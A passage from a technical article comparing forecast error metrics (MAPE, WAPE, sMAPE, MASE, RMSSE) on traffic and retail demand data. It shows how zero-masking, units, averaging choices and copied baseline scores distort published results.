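This also explains the enormous MAPEs in Gneiting's simulation of asset values. Those values are squares of normally distributed numbers, and their density is infinite at zero. The optimist's constant forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, and its MAPE was also about 100 times as high. When tiny values dominate, MAPE is approximately the forecast multiplied by the average of 1/Y, so smaller constant forecasts score better regardless of their quality.

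The infinite expectation can arise with continuous quantities, such as prices, rainfall or the power output of a wind farm, but not with counts. The smallest count above zero is 1, so once a mask has removed the zeros, the error as a fraction of the actual value cannot exceed the forecast or 1 (100%), whichever is larger.

### Substitutes for MAPE

The common substitutes are also unitless, but they divide by something other than the single actual value. The table below applies them to the five vehicle counts from the first section and to two variants in which the last road was empty. MASE and RMSSE need training data, so the table uses assumed training errors for a forecast that repeats the previous count: an average miss of 12 vehicles and a root mean squared error of 15.

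| Metric | Last actual value 2, forecast 8 | Last actual value 0, forecast 8 | Last actual value 0, forecast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 74.8% | undefined | undefined |
| WAPE | 9.3% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| sMAPE | 36.7% | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| MASE | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| RMSSE | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

### WAPE

The weighted absolute percentage error adds up all the errors before dividing:

WAPE = Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / Σ |yᵢ|

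For the five counts, WAPE is 41 / 442, or 9.3%, while MAPE is 74.8%. WAPE equals the MAE divided by the mean actual value. It is also a MAPE with each percentage error weighted in proportion to its actual value, so the miss of six vehicles on the nearly empty road adds 1.4 percentage points to WAPE, compared with 60 to MAPE. Some papers call WAPE WMAPE, and some call it normalised deviation when it covers a whole data set.

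WAPE is undefined only if all the actual values in the sum are zero. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that this is not so rare for a single intermittent series and a short horizon. A product that sells on one day in ten has a 5% chance of selling nothing in the 28 days of an M5 test period, so among thousands of such products the WAPE would be undefined for hundreds. Researchers can avoid this by summing over all products, but the result differs from an average of the separate WAPEs. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, reports the two separately and lists each undefined case with the series it affects, instead of replacing it with an arbitrary constant.

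Busy sites dominate WAPE. Suppose one bicycle station has 1,000 trips a day and a forecast error of 50, and another has 10 trips a day and an error of 10. The second forecast is off by 100%, yet the WAPE over both stations is 5.9%, and a perfect forecast for the small station would only lower it to 5.0%. For some users this is an advantage. *ReasonCast* (2026), a retail forecasting paper, uses WAPE as its main metric because it puts more emphasis on high-volume observations. An operator who has to keep every station supplied with bicycles would probably want a second metric.

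WAPE ranks methods exactly as MAE does on the same scored points, because every method in a table has the same denominator, but it makes the error easier to read. If a paper gives the MAE but not the WAPE, a reader can calculate it by dividing the MAE by the mean actual value. On the New York taxi grid, where the mean is 38.8 trips, an MAE of 10 trips is a WAPE of about 26%.

WAPE has another useful reference point, because a forecast of zero always scores exactly 100% when the actual values are not negative. *Switch-Hurdle* (2026), which proposes a model for intermittent demand, first tests four classical methods on a sample of in-house data:

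| Method | WAPE | MASE | WAPE ÷ MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (repeats the last value) | 111.14% | 1.2064 | 92.1 |
| SARIMAX (1,1,0) | 101.71% | 1.0757 | 94.55 |
| SARIMAX (1,1,1) | 97.67% | 1.0330 | 94.55 |
| Croston | 93.15% | 0.9852 | 94.55 |

Two of the four methods did worse than a forecast of zero demand, and Croston's method, which is designed for intermittent demand, beat the zero forecast by only seven points. The forecasts may still be useful, because WAPE, like MAE, favours a forecast of zero when most actual values are zero. The last column is the ratio of the two metrics, which should be the same for every method if both metrics are the same MAE divided by different constants. It is the same for three methods but lower for the naive forecast, so the naive forecast was probably scored on different points or its row contains a mistake.

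### sMAPE and other bounded errors

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error puts the forecast into the denominator as well:

sMAPE = (200%/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / (|yᵢ| + |ŷᵢ|)

Each term lies between 0% and 200%, so no single point can dominate the average. Some papers leave out the factor of 100, which makes the range 0 to 2. *Multi-Graph Convolutional-Recurrent Neural Network* (He, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this version for the Shenzhen metro.

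If the actual value is zero and the forecast is not, the numerator and denominator both equal the forecast, so the term is 200% whatever the forecast was. In the table above, the sMAPE is 52.7% whether the forecast for the empty road was 8 vehicles or 1. If both values are zero, the term is 0/0, and the researcher has to choose a convention. Most count it as a perfect forecast, so the term jumps from 0% to 200% when the forecast changes from exactly zero to slightly above zero.

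Ebrahim and colleagues' results for intermittent demand show how large this gap can be. These are three of their six methods on the longest series, with the lowest score for each metric in bold:

| Metric | Naive | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sMAPE | **86.0%** | 169.3% | 198.6% |
| MASE | 1.005 | 0.939 | **0.694** |
| RMSSE | 0.923 | **0.706** | 0.797 |

A different method scores best on each metric. The naive forecast repeats the last value, which is zero 70% of the time. In those cases it forecasts zero for all 12 steps and has zero sMAPE error at every step without demand. TimesFM-3 forecasts values close to zero but usually not equal to it, so it scores nearly 200% both when there is no demand and when there is some. An all-zero forecast would score about 60%. The naive forecast is far ahead on sMAPE but clearly last on both of the other metrics, and the researchers call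 sMAPE uninformative on these data.

sMAPE isn't symmetric in the ordinary sense either. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores 66.7%, although both miss by 50. The bias runs in the opposite direction to that of MAPE, so choosing methods by sMAPE may favour those that forecast slightly too much.

Caicedo and colleagues instead bounded the errors for the Bogotá stations by using the mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE). It replaces each percentage error with its arctangent, which is almost the same number for small errors and never exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. An error of 8% becomes 0.08, one of 100% becomes 0.79 and one of 300% becomes 1.25. At a closed station, though, any forecast above zero scores 1.57, whether it was for 10 passengers or 10,000, and a correct forecast of zero still gives 0/0. All their models kept forecasting passengers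 at closed stations, and MAAPE shows these errors but not their size.

### MASE

The mean absolute scaled error divides by the error of a simple forecast on the training data:

MASE = MAE / [ (1/(T − m)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| ]

Here T is the length of the training data, m is how many time steps back the simple forecast looks, and the sum runs from t = m + 1 to T. With m = 1, the simple forecast repeats the last value. With m = 288 and five-minute data, it repeats the value from the same time on the previous day. Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in 2006. A MASE of 0.68 means the average absolute error was 68% of the simple forecast's average absolute error on the training data.

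Zeros in the test data don't affect the MASE denominator, which is calculated from the training data. The denominator is zero only if the training series never changes from one period (or season) to the next, as when a product has not sold at all. This is rare, but in a second round of simulations with random parameters, Ebrahim and colleagues had to exclude 15 of 4,000 intermittent series for this reason.

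The denominator has other weaknesses. It measures the error of forecasts one step (or one season) ahead, while the numerator may cover a longer horizon, where forecasting is harder. For a random walk, a series that moves up or down by a random amount at each step, the best possible forecast repeats the last value, and its errors grow with the square root of the horizon. Over 12 steps, its MASE is about 2.4. A MASE above 1 therefore does not prove that a method is worse than the simple forecast over the same horizon. On one trending process in the simulation study, all six methods had a MASE of about 4. The denominator can also be unreliable when the training series is short. With 24 monthly values, it averages only 12 differences, and it varied by about a third from one simulated series to the next.

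MASE is harder to explain to outsiders than a percentage, and readers can't compare it across papers that use different values of m. Like MAE, it can also give the best score to a forecast of zero when most values are zero. *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025) tests methods on real intermittent data, and forecasting zero for every period gave the best MASE on three data sets. On one of them, Online Retail, the zero forecast scored 1.84, compared with 2.08 for TSB, a method designed for such data, and 2.41 for another method, EBB. The paper reports MASE only for completeness and does not base any decisions on it.

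In Ebrahim and colleagues' study, too, always forecasting zero gave the lowest MASE at every series length (0.67 to 0.72). TimesFM-3 came close, with 0.68 to 0.78, because its forecast is the median of its predicted distribution. Their calculations of bias and stock levels show that TimesFM-3's forecasts were too low by almost as much as a forecast of zero, which would lead to persistent stock-outs in a warehouse.

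### The squared error of the M5 competition

The M5 competition on Walmart sales used the root mean squared scaled error, or RMSSE. It has the same structure as MASE but squares the errors in both places:

RMSSE = √( MSE / [ (1/(T − 1)) Σ (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² ] )

The competition then averaged the RMSSEs of all series, giving more weight to products with higher recent revenue. Like MASE, the metric can be computed when the test data contain zeros and is undefined only if the training series is constant.

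The squares matter because the forecast with the lowest expected RMSSE is the mean, which is above zero for any product that sells at all. In the simulation study, the zero forecast had an RMSSE of 0.79 to 0.83, while simply forecasting the average of past demand gave 0.69 to 0.74. The difference between the metrics also shows up within a single model. Ebrahim and colleagues took two forecasts from the same TimesFM-3 output, the median and the average of the nine quantiles that the model produces:

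| TimesFM-3 forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Median | **0.68–0.78** | 0.77–0.81 |
| Average of quantiles | 0.92–1.00 | **0.69–0.76** |

Each range covers the four series lengths. The model has the same information in both rows, but reporting only MASE would make the version with the average look about a third worse.

Similar conflicts occur with real data. *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?* (2026) compares methods over horizons of 3, 6 and 12 months. CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, ranked best by MAE but performed poorly by RMSSE. TSB and two other methods for intermittent demand did well on both metrics.

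RMSSE is sensitive to outliers, since a single unusual day in the training data can inflate the denominator and make every later forecast look good. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore recommend RMSSE over MASE for intermittent series, where the rare sales are what matter, and MASE over RMSSE where the spikes are just noise. RMSSE also scores forecasts of the mean, which isn't always what a planner needs. Someone deciding how many spare parts to keep wants to know the level that demand will rarely exceed. *fable.intermittent* (2026), a benchmark of forecasting methods for intermittent series, reports RMSSE together with scores for several quantiles. On its data set of car parts, the method WSS ranked ninth by RMSSE but first on the 97.5% quantile, the level that demand should exceed only once in 40 periods.

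### The case for keeping MAPE

MAPE remains popular partly because a manager can understand that a forecast missed by 7% on average without knowing the unit or the size of the business. Caicedo and colleagues rejected MAPE for their own data, but they note that MAE and RMSE depend on the size of the observations and so are little help in comparing one method across several data sets, a problem that MAPE solves. Hewamalage and colleagues add that people devised percentage errors for goods that sell in large volumes every period, and that nearly any metric suits stable data well above zero.

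Many published uses of MAPE involve values that stay well above zero. Caicedo and colleagues list three earlier public transport studies with MAPEs of 3.4%, 5.0% and 7.1%. These studies covered three busy stations, one metro line and the monthly totals of an entire network, none of which is likely to come near zero. A fourth study on their list reported sMAPE. It forecast hourly passengers on 1,091 separate bus lines, where hours with no passengers are much more likely.

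The simulation study also contains good evidence that MAPE is harmless far from zero, although Ebrahim and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from it. They write that MAPE reorders the methods on a seasonal process with values around 100. MAPE puts the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from 12 periods earlier, in first place, whereas AutoARIMA has the lowest MASE on all but the shortest series. They blame MAPE's unequal treatment of high and low forecasts. But their MAPEs are averages over all four series lengths, including the shortest, on which AutoARIMA did badly. Averaging the MASEs in the same way removes the conflict:

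| Method | MAPE | MASE | MAPE ÷ MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.36% | 1.03 | 2.30 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.80% | 1.23 | 2.29 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.86% | 1.27 | 2.26 |
| Combination of three methods | 4.54% | 2.00 | 2.26 |
| AutoETS | 4.99% | 2.20 | 2.26 |
| Theta | 7.47% | 3.29 | 2.27 |

Both metrics rank the methods in the same order, and the ratio between the metrics is almost constant. The two rankings are also identical on five of the other seven processes with a defined MAPE. On the remaining two, only methods whose MASEs are within 5% of each other change places. So where all values are close to 100, MAPE is little more than a rescaled MAE.

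Like MAPE, WAPE is unit-free and easy to read, but it is still defined when some actual values are zero. The two give similar numbers when the data are fairly even and far from zero, and WAPE is safer otherwise. This is a strong argument for making WAPE the default in demand forecasting. The argument is weaker when a table also reports MAE, because WAPE ranks the methods in the same order as MAE, while MAPE can show that a method does badly at low values.

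A percentage is also less informative than it seems. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a MAPE of 1% may be good or bad for a particular series, and only a comparison with a simple baseline can show which. They also warn about series with regular peaks. Because MAPE divides by the actual value, a large error at a peak can count no more than a small one at a trough, which is unhelpful to an electricity company that has to meet peak demand.

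For road speeds, dividing by the actual speed arguably makes MAPE more useful to drivers. Motorway speeds are seldom near zero once missing readings have been masked out, and low speeds occur in traffic jams, when drivers most need a forecast. If a model forecasts 60 mph and traffic is crawling at 15, the percentage error is 300%. If it forecasts 15 mph and traffic is moving at 60, the error is 75%. A missed jam therefore counts four times as much in MAPE as a false alarm of the same size, which many drivers might think is right. DCRNN's scores on the Los Angeles data are consistent with this account. Its MAE of 2.77 mph and MAPE of 7.3% at 15 minutes imply a typical speed of 38 mph at the points that determine the MAPE, which is well below free-flowing traffic but far from zero.

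On flow data, the same division has the opposite effect. The low values come mostly from quiet roads at night, so MAPE gives the most weight to errors of a few vehicles that make no practical difference.

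## How zeros, units and averaging change the number

Researchers handle zeros in the data in several ways when they compute MAPE. They also use different units and average errors differently over sensors, batches and time steps. Two papers can therefore report different quantities as "MAPE" for identical forecasts. These choices also change MAE and RMSE, usually by less.

### A sixth point with no traffic

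Suppose that the five vehicle counts from the first section get a sixth, from an interval in which no vehicle passed the sensor and the forecast was 3. The MAPE of these forecasts could be any of the following:

| Treatment of small actual values | Points in the average | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the zero | 5 | 74.8% |
| Count the zero as a percentage error of 0 | 6 | 62.4% |
| Raise every denominator below 1 to 1 | 6 | 112.4% |
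| Add 1 to every denominator | 6 | 94.9% |
| Raise every denominator below 10 to 10 | 6 | 27.4% |
| Add 0.00000001 to every denominator | 6 | about 5,000,000,000% |
| Mask all actual values below 10 | 4 | 18.5% |
| Mask all actual values of 10 or less | 3 | 8.1% |

Almost all of the 5 billion per cent comes from the new point. Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but an error of 3 divided by 0.00000001 is still 300 million, or 30 billion per cent. Averaged over six points, that adds 5 billion per cent to the MAPE. A constant ten times smaller would make the MAPE about ten times larger.

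A floor distorts the errors less than adding a constant to every denominator, because it raises only the denominators below it. A floor of 1 suits counts fairly well because the smallest nonzero count is 1, so only the zeros change. Adding 1 to every denominator lowers the error on the road with two vehicles from 300% to 200%.

Including the sixth point, the empty road, lowers MAE from 8.2 to 7.33 vehicles and RMSE from 8.50 to 7.85, because its miss of three vehicles is smaller than the average miss. But with a floor of 1, including it makes MAPE much worse.

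### A masked metric, step by step

*GAS-PFN* calls masking the zeros standard practice in traffic forecasting. A Python file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, contains functions that do this. Its MAPE function works as follows:

1. It gives each point a 1 if the actual value is above 0.001 and a 0 otherwise. These ones and zeros are the mask.
2. It divides the mask by its own mean. Five of the six points count, so the mean is 5/6 and each 1 becomes 1.2.
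3. It divides each absolute error by the actual value. At the sixth point this is 3/0, which the computer records as infinity.
4. It multiplies the results by the mask. Infinity times zero gives "not a number", a special value for undefined results.
5. It replaces every "not a number" with 0 and averages over all six points.

| Actual value | Forecast | Rescaled mask | Error ÷ actual value | Product |
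|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 1.2 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 150 | 160 | 1.2 | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| 80 | 90 | 1.2 | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 15 | 1.2 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 1.2 | 300.0% | 360.0% |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | infinity | not a number, then 0 |
| **Mean** | | | | **74.8%** |

The factor of 1.2 corrects the average because the function divides by six although only five points count (1.2/6 = 1/5). Without this factor, the MAPE would be 62.4%, as in the second row of the previous table.

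Replacing "not a number" with 0 can hide failures. If a model breaks down and its forecasts are "not a number", the function gives them an error of 0, the best possible score. A batch (a group of test samples scored together) also scores 0 if it has no valid actual values, because the mean of the mask is then 0 and the rescaling is 0/0. Torch Spatiotemporal, a Python library for forecasting with sensor networks, instead removes the masked points before averaging. An empty batch then returns "not a number", which a user is more likely to notice.

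The Hugging Face file also has a second set of functions, under the comment "DCRNN", that mask only actual values exactly equal to 0. For counts, this gives the same result as the 0.001 cut-off, since no count lies between 0 and 0.001. For speeds the results may differ, because programs usually rescale the data for training and convert it back for scoring, and rounding can turn a zero into a tiny number. Near 54 mph, single-precision numbers are about 0.000004 apart. If a zero comes back as 0.000004 and the forecast is 60 mph, the percentage error is 1.5 billion per cent, which alone would add more than 1,000 percentage points to a MAPE over 1.4 million points. The 0.001 cut-off prevents this.

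The rules also differ when the data mark a missing reading as NaN ("not a number") instead of zero. The cut-off rule excludes that reading from the average. The DCRNN functions include it, because NaN is not equal to 0, and then set its error to 0, so each missing reading lowers the average error.

### Which points researchers leave out

Masking missing road-speed readings strongly affects MAE as well as MAPE. In METR-LA, 8.11% of the readings are missing. If a model had an MAE of 3 mph on the real readings and forecast 60 mph wherever a reading was missing, counting the missing readings as zeros would raise its MAE to about 7.6 mph.

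Some researchers leave zeros out of all their metrics and report how many there were. Lin, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Network-wide Multi-step Traffic Volume Prediction using Graph Convolutional Gated Recurrent Neural Network*, forecast vehicle counts at 150 sensors in Los Angeles. Zeros make up 0.03% of the test entries in their 15-minute data and 0.008% in their hourly data, or about 380 of 4.7 million hourly entries. Even if the model had missed each of those 380 by 5,000 vehicles, counting them would have raised its MAE of 343.4 by only about 0.4. Because the paper reports the share of zeros, readers can see that leaving them out hardly affects MAE here.

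Liang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *STGAtt*, also drop zeros from every metric because, they say, a flow of zero often means a closed road or a system error. But one of their two data sets records passengers at Shanghai metro stations, where a zero may just mean that there were no passengers in that 15-minute interval. Their printed formulas divide by the number of all points, and only a sentence after the formulas mentions that zeros are masked, so a reader who programs the formulas as printed will get different numbers.

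Leaving out zeros changes MAE a lot when they are real and common. Suppose half the cells in a taxi grid have no trips and an average absolute error of 1, and the other half have trips and an average absolute error of 19. The same forecasts have an MAE of 10 over all cells and 19 if a mask excludes the zeros.

Masking real zeros also changes which forecast is best. The product in the second section sells nothing on six days out of ten and 1, 2, 5 and 12 units on the other four. Under ordinary MAE, the best constant forecast is zero. With the zeros masked, only the four selling days count, so any forecast between 2 and 5 gives the lowest error, 3.5 units, while a forecast of zero gives 5. The best forecast is now too high on the six days without sales, and the masked MAE leaves out the errors on those days.

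Another common arrangement is to mask zeros only in MAPE. *UniST-Pred* (Wang, Difallah and colleagues, 2026) does this for New York taxi trips, speeds around San Francisco and simulated traffic. It masks "zero and near-zero values" but does not give the cut-off. The cut-off probably matters on the taxi data, where errors above 100% are easy to make in cells with one or two trips and the MAPEs of the 11 methods run from 32.6% to 170%. The paper's own model has an MAE of 4.70 trips and a MAPE of 41.6%, but the two are averaged over different cells, so dividing MAE by MAPE to estimate the typical actual value, as in the previous section, is not valid here.

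By default, the functions in UCTB, a library for urban traffic prediction, work the same way, with a threshold of 0 in MAPE and none in MAE or RMSE. The user can set a higher threshold, for example 10 trips, if nearly empty cells don't matter to a dispatcher. On the New York grid, where at least half of all values are zero, a threshold of 10 would discard more than half the data, and a model that forecasts trips in empty cells would not be penalized.

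UCTB's documentation is also inconsistent about values exactly at the threshold. It describes removing data "smaller or equal to" the threshold for MAE and RMSE, but only data "smaller than" it for MAPE. Taken literally, the MAPE rule would keep zeros at the default threshold of 0, which can't be the intention. With a cut-off of 10 on the example data, the MAPE is 18.5% if the count of exactly 10 is kept and 8.1% if it is removed, as the last two rows of the first table show.

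### A floor of unknown size

Retail researchers can't mask zeros as freely, because days without sales are a large part of what they forecast. Lei, Ma and Jackson (2026), in *A Predict-then-Correct Loop*, put a floor under the denominator of MAPE, which they describe only as a small positive constant. They then compare several methods with a reference forecast from LightGBM, a model made of many small decision trees, on Walmart sales. These are the results for products with erratic and intermittent demand, where a positive number is an improvement on the reference:

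| Method | Change in MAPE | Change in MAE |
|---|---|---|
| ETS | −14.24% | +3.82% |
| ARIMA | −14.77% | +3.67% |
| TiDE | −21.97% | +4.38% |
| TFT | −25.38% | +4.81% |
| N-BEATS | −26.85% | +5.19% |

All five are better than the reference on MAE and much worse on MAPE. Lei and colleagues attribute the poor MAPE of N-BEATS, a neural network, to overfitting. The floor could produce the same pattern by itself. If the floor is a tiny constant ε, the days without sales dominate, and

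MAPE ≈ (100% / nε) × (sum of the forecasts on days without sales).

When a researcher compares two methods by their percentage difference, n and the floor ε cancel. The comparison then shows only which method forecast more sales on days when nothing sold. N-BEATS would be 27% worse because its forecasts on those days added up to 27% more. If the floor were 1 unit, errors on selling days would also affect the percentages. The table gives only relative changes, so a reader can't work out the floor from the size of the MAPEs.

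Torch Spatiotemporal adds a small constant to the denominator instead of using a floor, and masks only the points the user specifies. A user who forgets the mask when computing MAPE on taxi counts will get a very large number, so the mistake is at least easy to notice.

### Missing readings that are not zero

A rule based on the actual value finds missing readings only if the data store them as zeros. *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models* (Li, Chen and Jin, 2026) uses 2019 records from 498 road sensors in England, with 10.73% of the speeds missing. The program fills each gap with a constant that becomes a positive speed after conversion to miles per hour. A rule that keeps every value above zero would have kept these filled-in speeds, which make up about a tenth of the values. Li, Chen and Jin avoided this by separately recording whether each reading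 exists and masking with that record.

The mistake would have been hard to spot because a missing speed filled in as about 60 mph, the average in these data, produces ordinary percentage errors, while an unmasked zero makes MAPE extremely large. On a free-flowing road, the filled-in value might even improve the score.

An indicator also keeps real zeros from being mistaken for failures. In the English data, another 0.32% of the records have a volume of zero because no vehicle passed. A mask on zeros would discard these along with the gaps.

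### Standardised data

Researchers usually standardise data before training a neural network, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The model's errors are then in standard deviations, and some papers report them without converting back. Shao and colleagues note that papers on long-term forecasting usually report only MAE and MSE on standardised data, which makes the errors look very low. They scored four models both ways on ETTh1, a set of hourly measurements from an electricity transformer:

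| Model | MAE, standardised | MAE, original units | MAPE, original units | WAPE, original units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.426 | 1.60 | 64.38% | 34.49% |
| Crossformer | 0.456 | 1.83 | 64.96% | 39.44% |
| FEDformer | 0.460 | 1.71 | 68.92% | 36.89% |
| Autoformer | 0.483 | 1.74 | 69.96% | 37.61% |

PatchTST's errors add up to about a third of the actual values, which is hard to tell from its MAE of 0.426. Crossformer is second on standardised MAE but last on MAE in original units. Standardising gives each series in the data set about the same weight, whereas in original units the series with the largest swings count most, and Crossformer presumably does worse on those. It is also second on MAPE but last on WAPE.

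Percentage errors make no sense on standardised data, because zero there means average traffic, not no traffic. The five vehicle counts have a mean of 88.4 and a standard deviation of 77.4. Standardising them gives an MAE of 0.106 and lowers the MAPE from 74.8% to 31.5%. The largest percentage error is now 119%, for the road with 80 vehicles, because 80 is close to the average. The error for the nearly empty road falls from 300% to 7%. A mask that keeps only standardised values above 0.001 would also drop every count below the average, leaving two points with a MAPE of 12.6%.

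### Other units, and the same name for different things

Converting vehicles per five minutes to vehicles per hour multiplies the MAE and RMSE by 12 and the MSE by 144, while MAPE and WAPE stay the same. The conversion is easy to get wrong when the code and the paper use different units. In the study of English roads, the code records volume as an average count per 15 minutes and speed as a sum of 15-minute averages. For half-hour intervals, Li and colleagues therefore multiplied the volume error by 4 and halved the speed error. Without the conversion, the volume MAE of 124.33 vehicles per hour would have appeared as 31.08, and the speed MAE of 1.55 mph as 3.10.

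Changing the time step can change the difficulty of the forecast as well as the units. Liang and colleagues interpolated the Shanghai metro data from 15-minute to 5-minute steps to match their road data, so two of every three values they score are interpolated. The interpolated value for 8:05 depends on the count for 8:15, so extending the line through the 8:00 and 8:05 values gives the 8:15 count exactly. A forecast for 8:20 made at 8:05 is therefore nominally 15 minutes ahead but effectively only five.

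MAPE functions also differ in whether they return a percentage or a ratio. The ones in Torch Spatiotemporal and the Hugging Face file return a ratio, such as 0.073 for 7.3%. Copying the ratio into a table with a per cent sign makes the error look 100 times smaller. Dividing the MAE by the MAPE usually reveals the mistake, because the result should be close to a typical value in the data. For DCRNN on METR-LA, a MAPE of 0.073% would imply a typical speed of 3,800 mph instead of 38 mph.

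Metrics with more complicated denominators vary more between implementations. In Torch Spatiotemporal, the function for WAPE is named MRE. The library's MASE function divides by the average step-to-step change in the actual values it is scoring, normally the test data, whereas Hyndman and Koehler's MASE uses the training data. The library's function also removes masked points before it computes these changes, so it treats the readings before and after a sensor failure as consecutive, even if they are hours apart.

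### Averaging over forecast horizons

Suppose that a model has an RMSE of 3 at one horizon and 5 at another, with the same number of points at each. The average of the two is 4. Pooling all the squared errors before taking the root gives √((9 + 25) / 2) = √17, or 4.12. The pooled figure is never lower than the average, and the gap depends on how much the separate RMSEs differ:

pooled RMSE² = (average RMSE)² + Var(RMSE)

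Here 17 = 16 + 1. For MAE the two methods agree if every horizon has the same number of scored points.

Over a typical range of horizons, averaging the RMSEs gives nearly the same result as pooling the squared errors and then taking the root. Liang and colleagues list RMSEs for DCRNN on PEMS-BAY of 2.95, 3.97 and 4.74 mph at 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The average of these is 3.89 mph, and the pooled RMSE is about 3.96 mph.

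The meaning of "60 minutes" makes a bigger difference, because it can be either the error at the 12th five-minute step or the average over steps 1 to 12. Wang and colleagues score PEMS-BAY at the 12th step, where DCRNN's MAE is 2.07 mph. GAS-PFN's results are cumulative, so its 90-minute error is the average over all 18 steps. On METR-LA its MAEs for 30, 60 and 90 minutes are 3.97, 4.83 and 5.50 mph. Since each figure includes the earlier steps, the average for the last six steps alone is about 3 × 5.50 − 2 × 4.83 = 6.84 mph. A reader who took 5.50 mph as the error at the 18th step would think the model clearly more accurate than it is.

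### Averaging over batches and sensors

Many programs compute a metric for each batch and then average the results, which gives small batches too much weight. The English test set has 3,492 samples in batches of 32, so the last batch has only four, and each of those counts eight times as much as a sample in a full batch. Li and colleagues recomputed the MAE of one model over all points and got 124.64 vehicles per hour instead of 124.33. If the missing values are spread evenly, this gap implies that the error in the last batch was about 39 vehicles per hour below average. That is plausible because the test period ends late on New Year's Eve, when traffic is lighter and errors tend to be smaller. The difference was between 0.31 and 0.55 for all their models and always in the same direction, so it did not affect their comparisons.

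The Hugging Face file instead fills the last batch by repeating the last sample. With batches of 64 and the 6,837 test windows that GAS-PFN uses on METR-LA, it would add 11 copies of the last window, which would then count 12 times unless the scoring script removes the copies.

Averaging RMSE over batches can also lower it, because the root is taken for each batch before averaging. With one point per batch, each RMSE is just the absolute error, so their average is the MAE. For the five vehicle counts this gives 8.2, while a single batch of five gives 8.50. Larger batches of equal size bring the result closer to the pooled RMSE, so a researcher with a smaller graphics card may report a slightly lower RMSE for the same forecasts. The effect is usually modest because real batches contain thousands of points, but it remains if some batches fall at night and others in the rush hour.

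Sensors differ far more than horizons or batches do. If a quiet road has an RMSE of 5 vehicles and a motorway one of 50, the average is 27.5 and the pooled RMSE is 35.5. The averaging method affects WAPE even more. The previous section's two bicycle stations, one busy and one quiet, have separate WAPEs of 5% and 100%, which average 52.5%, but the WAPE over both is 5.9%.

Masks add to the problem because they leave some sensors with fewer points. Suppose one sensor has 100 valid readings and an MAE of 2 mph, and another, which was broken most of the time, has 10 valid readings and an MAE of 12 mph. The MAE is 2.9 mph averaged over all readings and 7 mph averaged over the two sensors.

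### Averaging over data sets

GAS-PFN reduces MSE by 34.0% on average compared with TimePFN, an earlier model of the same type, across six data sets at 90 minutes. This is the average of six reductions, which range from −6% on METR-LA (where GAS-PFN is worse) to 50% on PEMS07. Averaging each model's six MSEs before comparing them gives a reduction of 48.3%, because the flow data sets have MSEs in the thousands and the speed data sets have MSEs of about 120 or less. Either figure could be called the "average improvement in MSE", but the first is better here because it doesn't add squared miles per hour to squared vehicles.

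## How far published scores for the same model differ

Two teams that compute MAE in exactly the same way will still rarely get the same score for the same model, because each trains it separately. A score copied from another paper therefore depends on that paper's training as well as its metric code. On the standard traffic data, the resulting differences are often much larger than the gap between one good model and the next.

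### Graph WaveNet and DCRNN in ten papers

The best evidence comes from BasicTS+, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues. They collected the scores that highly cited papers report for two popular baselines, DCRNN and Graph WaveNet, on the PEMS04 and PEMS08 traffic flow data. Graph WaveNet is a 2019 model that learns some of the links between sensors from the data. They say all the papers use the same set-up, with 12 time steps as input and the next 12 as the forecast. They then trained both models themselves. The tables identify each paper by the model it introduced, and each cell lists MAE, RMSE and MAPE in that order.

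| Source of the Graph WaveNet score | PEMS04 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|
| STSGCN, STFGNN, StemGNN, SCINet, MSDR | 25.45 / 39.70 / 17.29% | 19.13 / 31.05 / 12.68% |
| STGODE, STG-NCDE | 24.89 / 39.66 / 17.29% | 18.28 / 30.04 / 12.15% |
| ASTGNN | 19.36 / 31.72 / 13.31% | 15.07 / 23.85 / 9.51% |
| Z-GCNETs | 28.15 / 39.88 / 18.52% | 20.30 / 30.82 / 13.84% |
| BasicTS+ | **18.80 / 30.14 / 13.19%** | **14.67 / 23.55 / 9.46%** |

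| Source of the DCRNN score | PEMS04 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|
| STSGCN, STFGNN, StemGNN, SCINet, MSDR | 24.70 / 38.12 / 17.12% | 17.86 / 27.83 / 11.45% |
| STGODE | 24.63 / 37.65 / 17.01% | 17.46 / 27.83 / 11.39% |
| ASTGNN | 23.65 / 37.12 / 16.05% | 18.22 / 28.29 / 11.56% |
| Z-GCNETs, AGCRN, STG-NCDE | 21.22 / 33.44 / 14.17% | 16.82 / 26.36 / 10.92% |
| BasicTS+ | **19.66 / 31.18 / 13.45%** | **15.23 / 24.17 / 10.21%** |

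The published MAEs for Graph WaveNet on PEMS04 range from 19.36 to 28.15 vehicles. The benchmark's run scored 18.80, which is 33% below the worst published score. DCRNN varies less. Its largest gap is 20% on PEMS04 and 16% on PEMS08.

Many of these papers evidently did not train the baselines themselves. Five of them print the same 12 figures, and four of those five very probably copied them from the oldest, the STSGCN paper from 2020. The nine papers with a Graph WaveNet score thus contain only four separate measurements. The STG-NCDE paper from 2022 shares its Graph WaveNet row with one earlier paper and its DCRNN row with two others, so the two rows probably come from different teams with different training code.

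The copying also affects which baseline looks better. Eight of the nine papers that score both models on PEMS04 have DCRNN ahead of Graph WaveNet. The ASTGNN paper and BasicTS+ have Graph WaveNet ahead, by 4.29 and 0.86 vehicles respectively. Five of the eight papers that favor DCRNN print the same result, so counting papers overstates the evidence for it.

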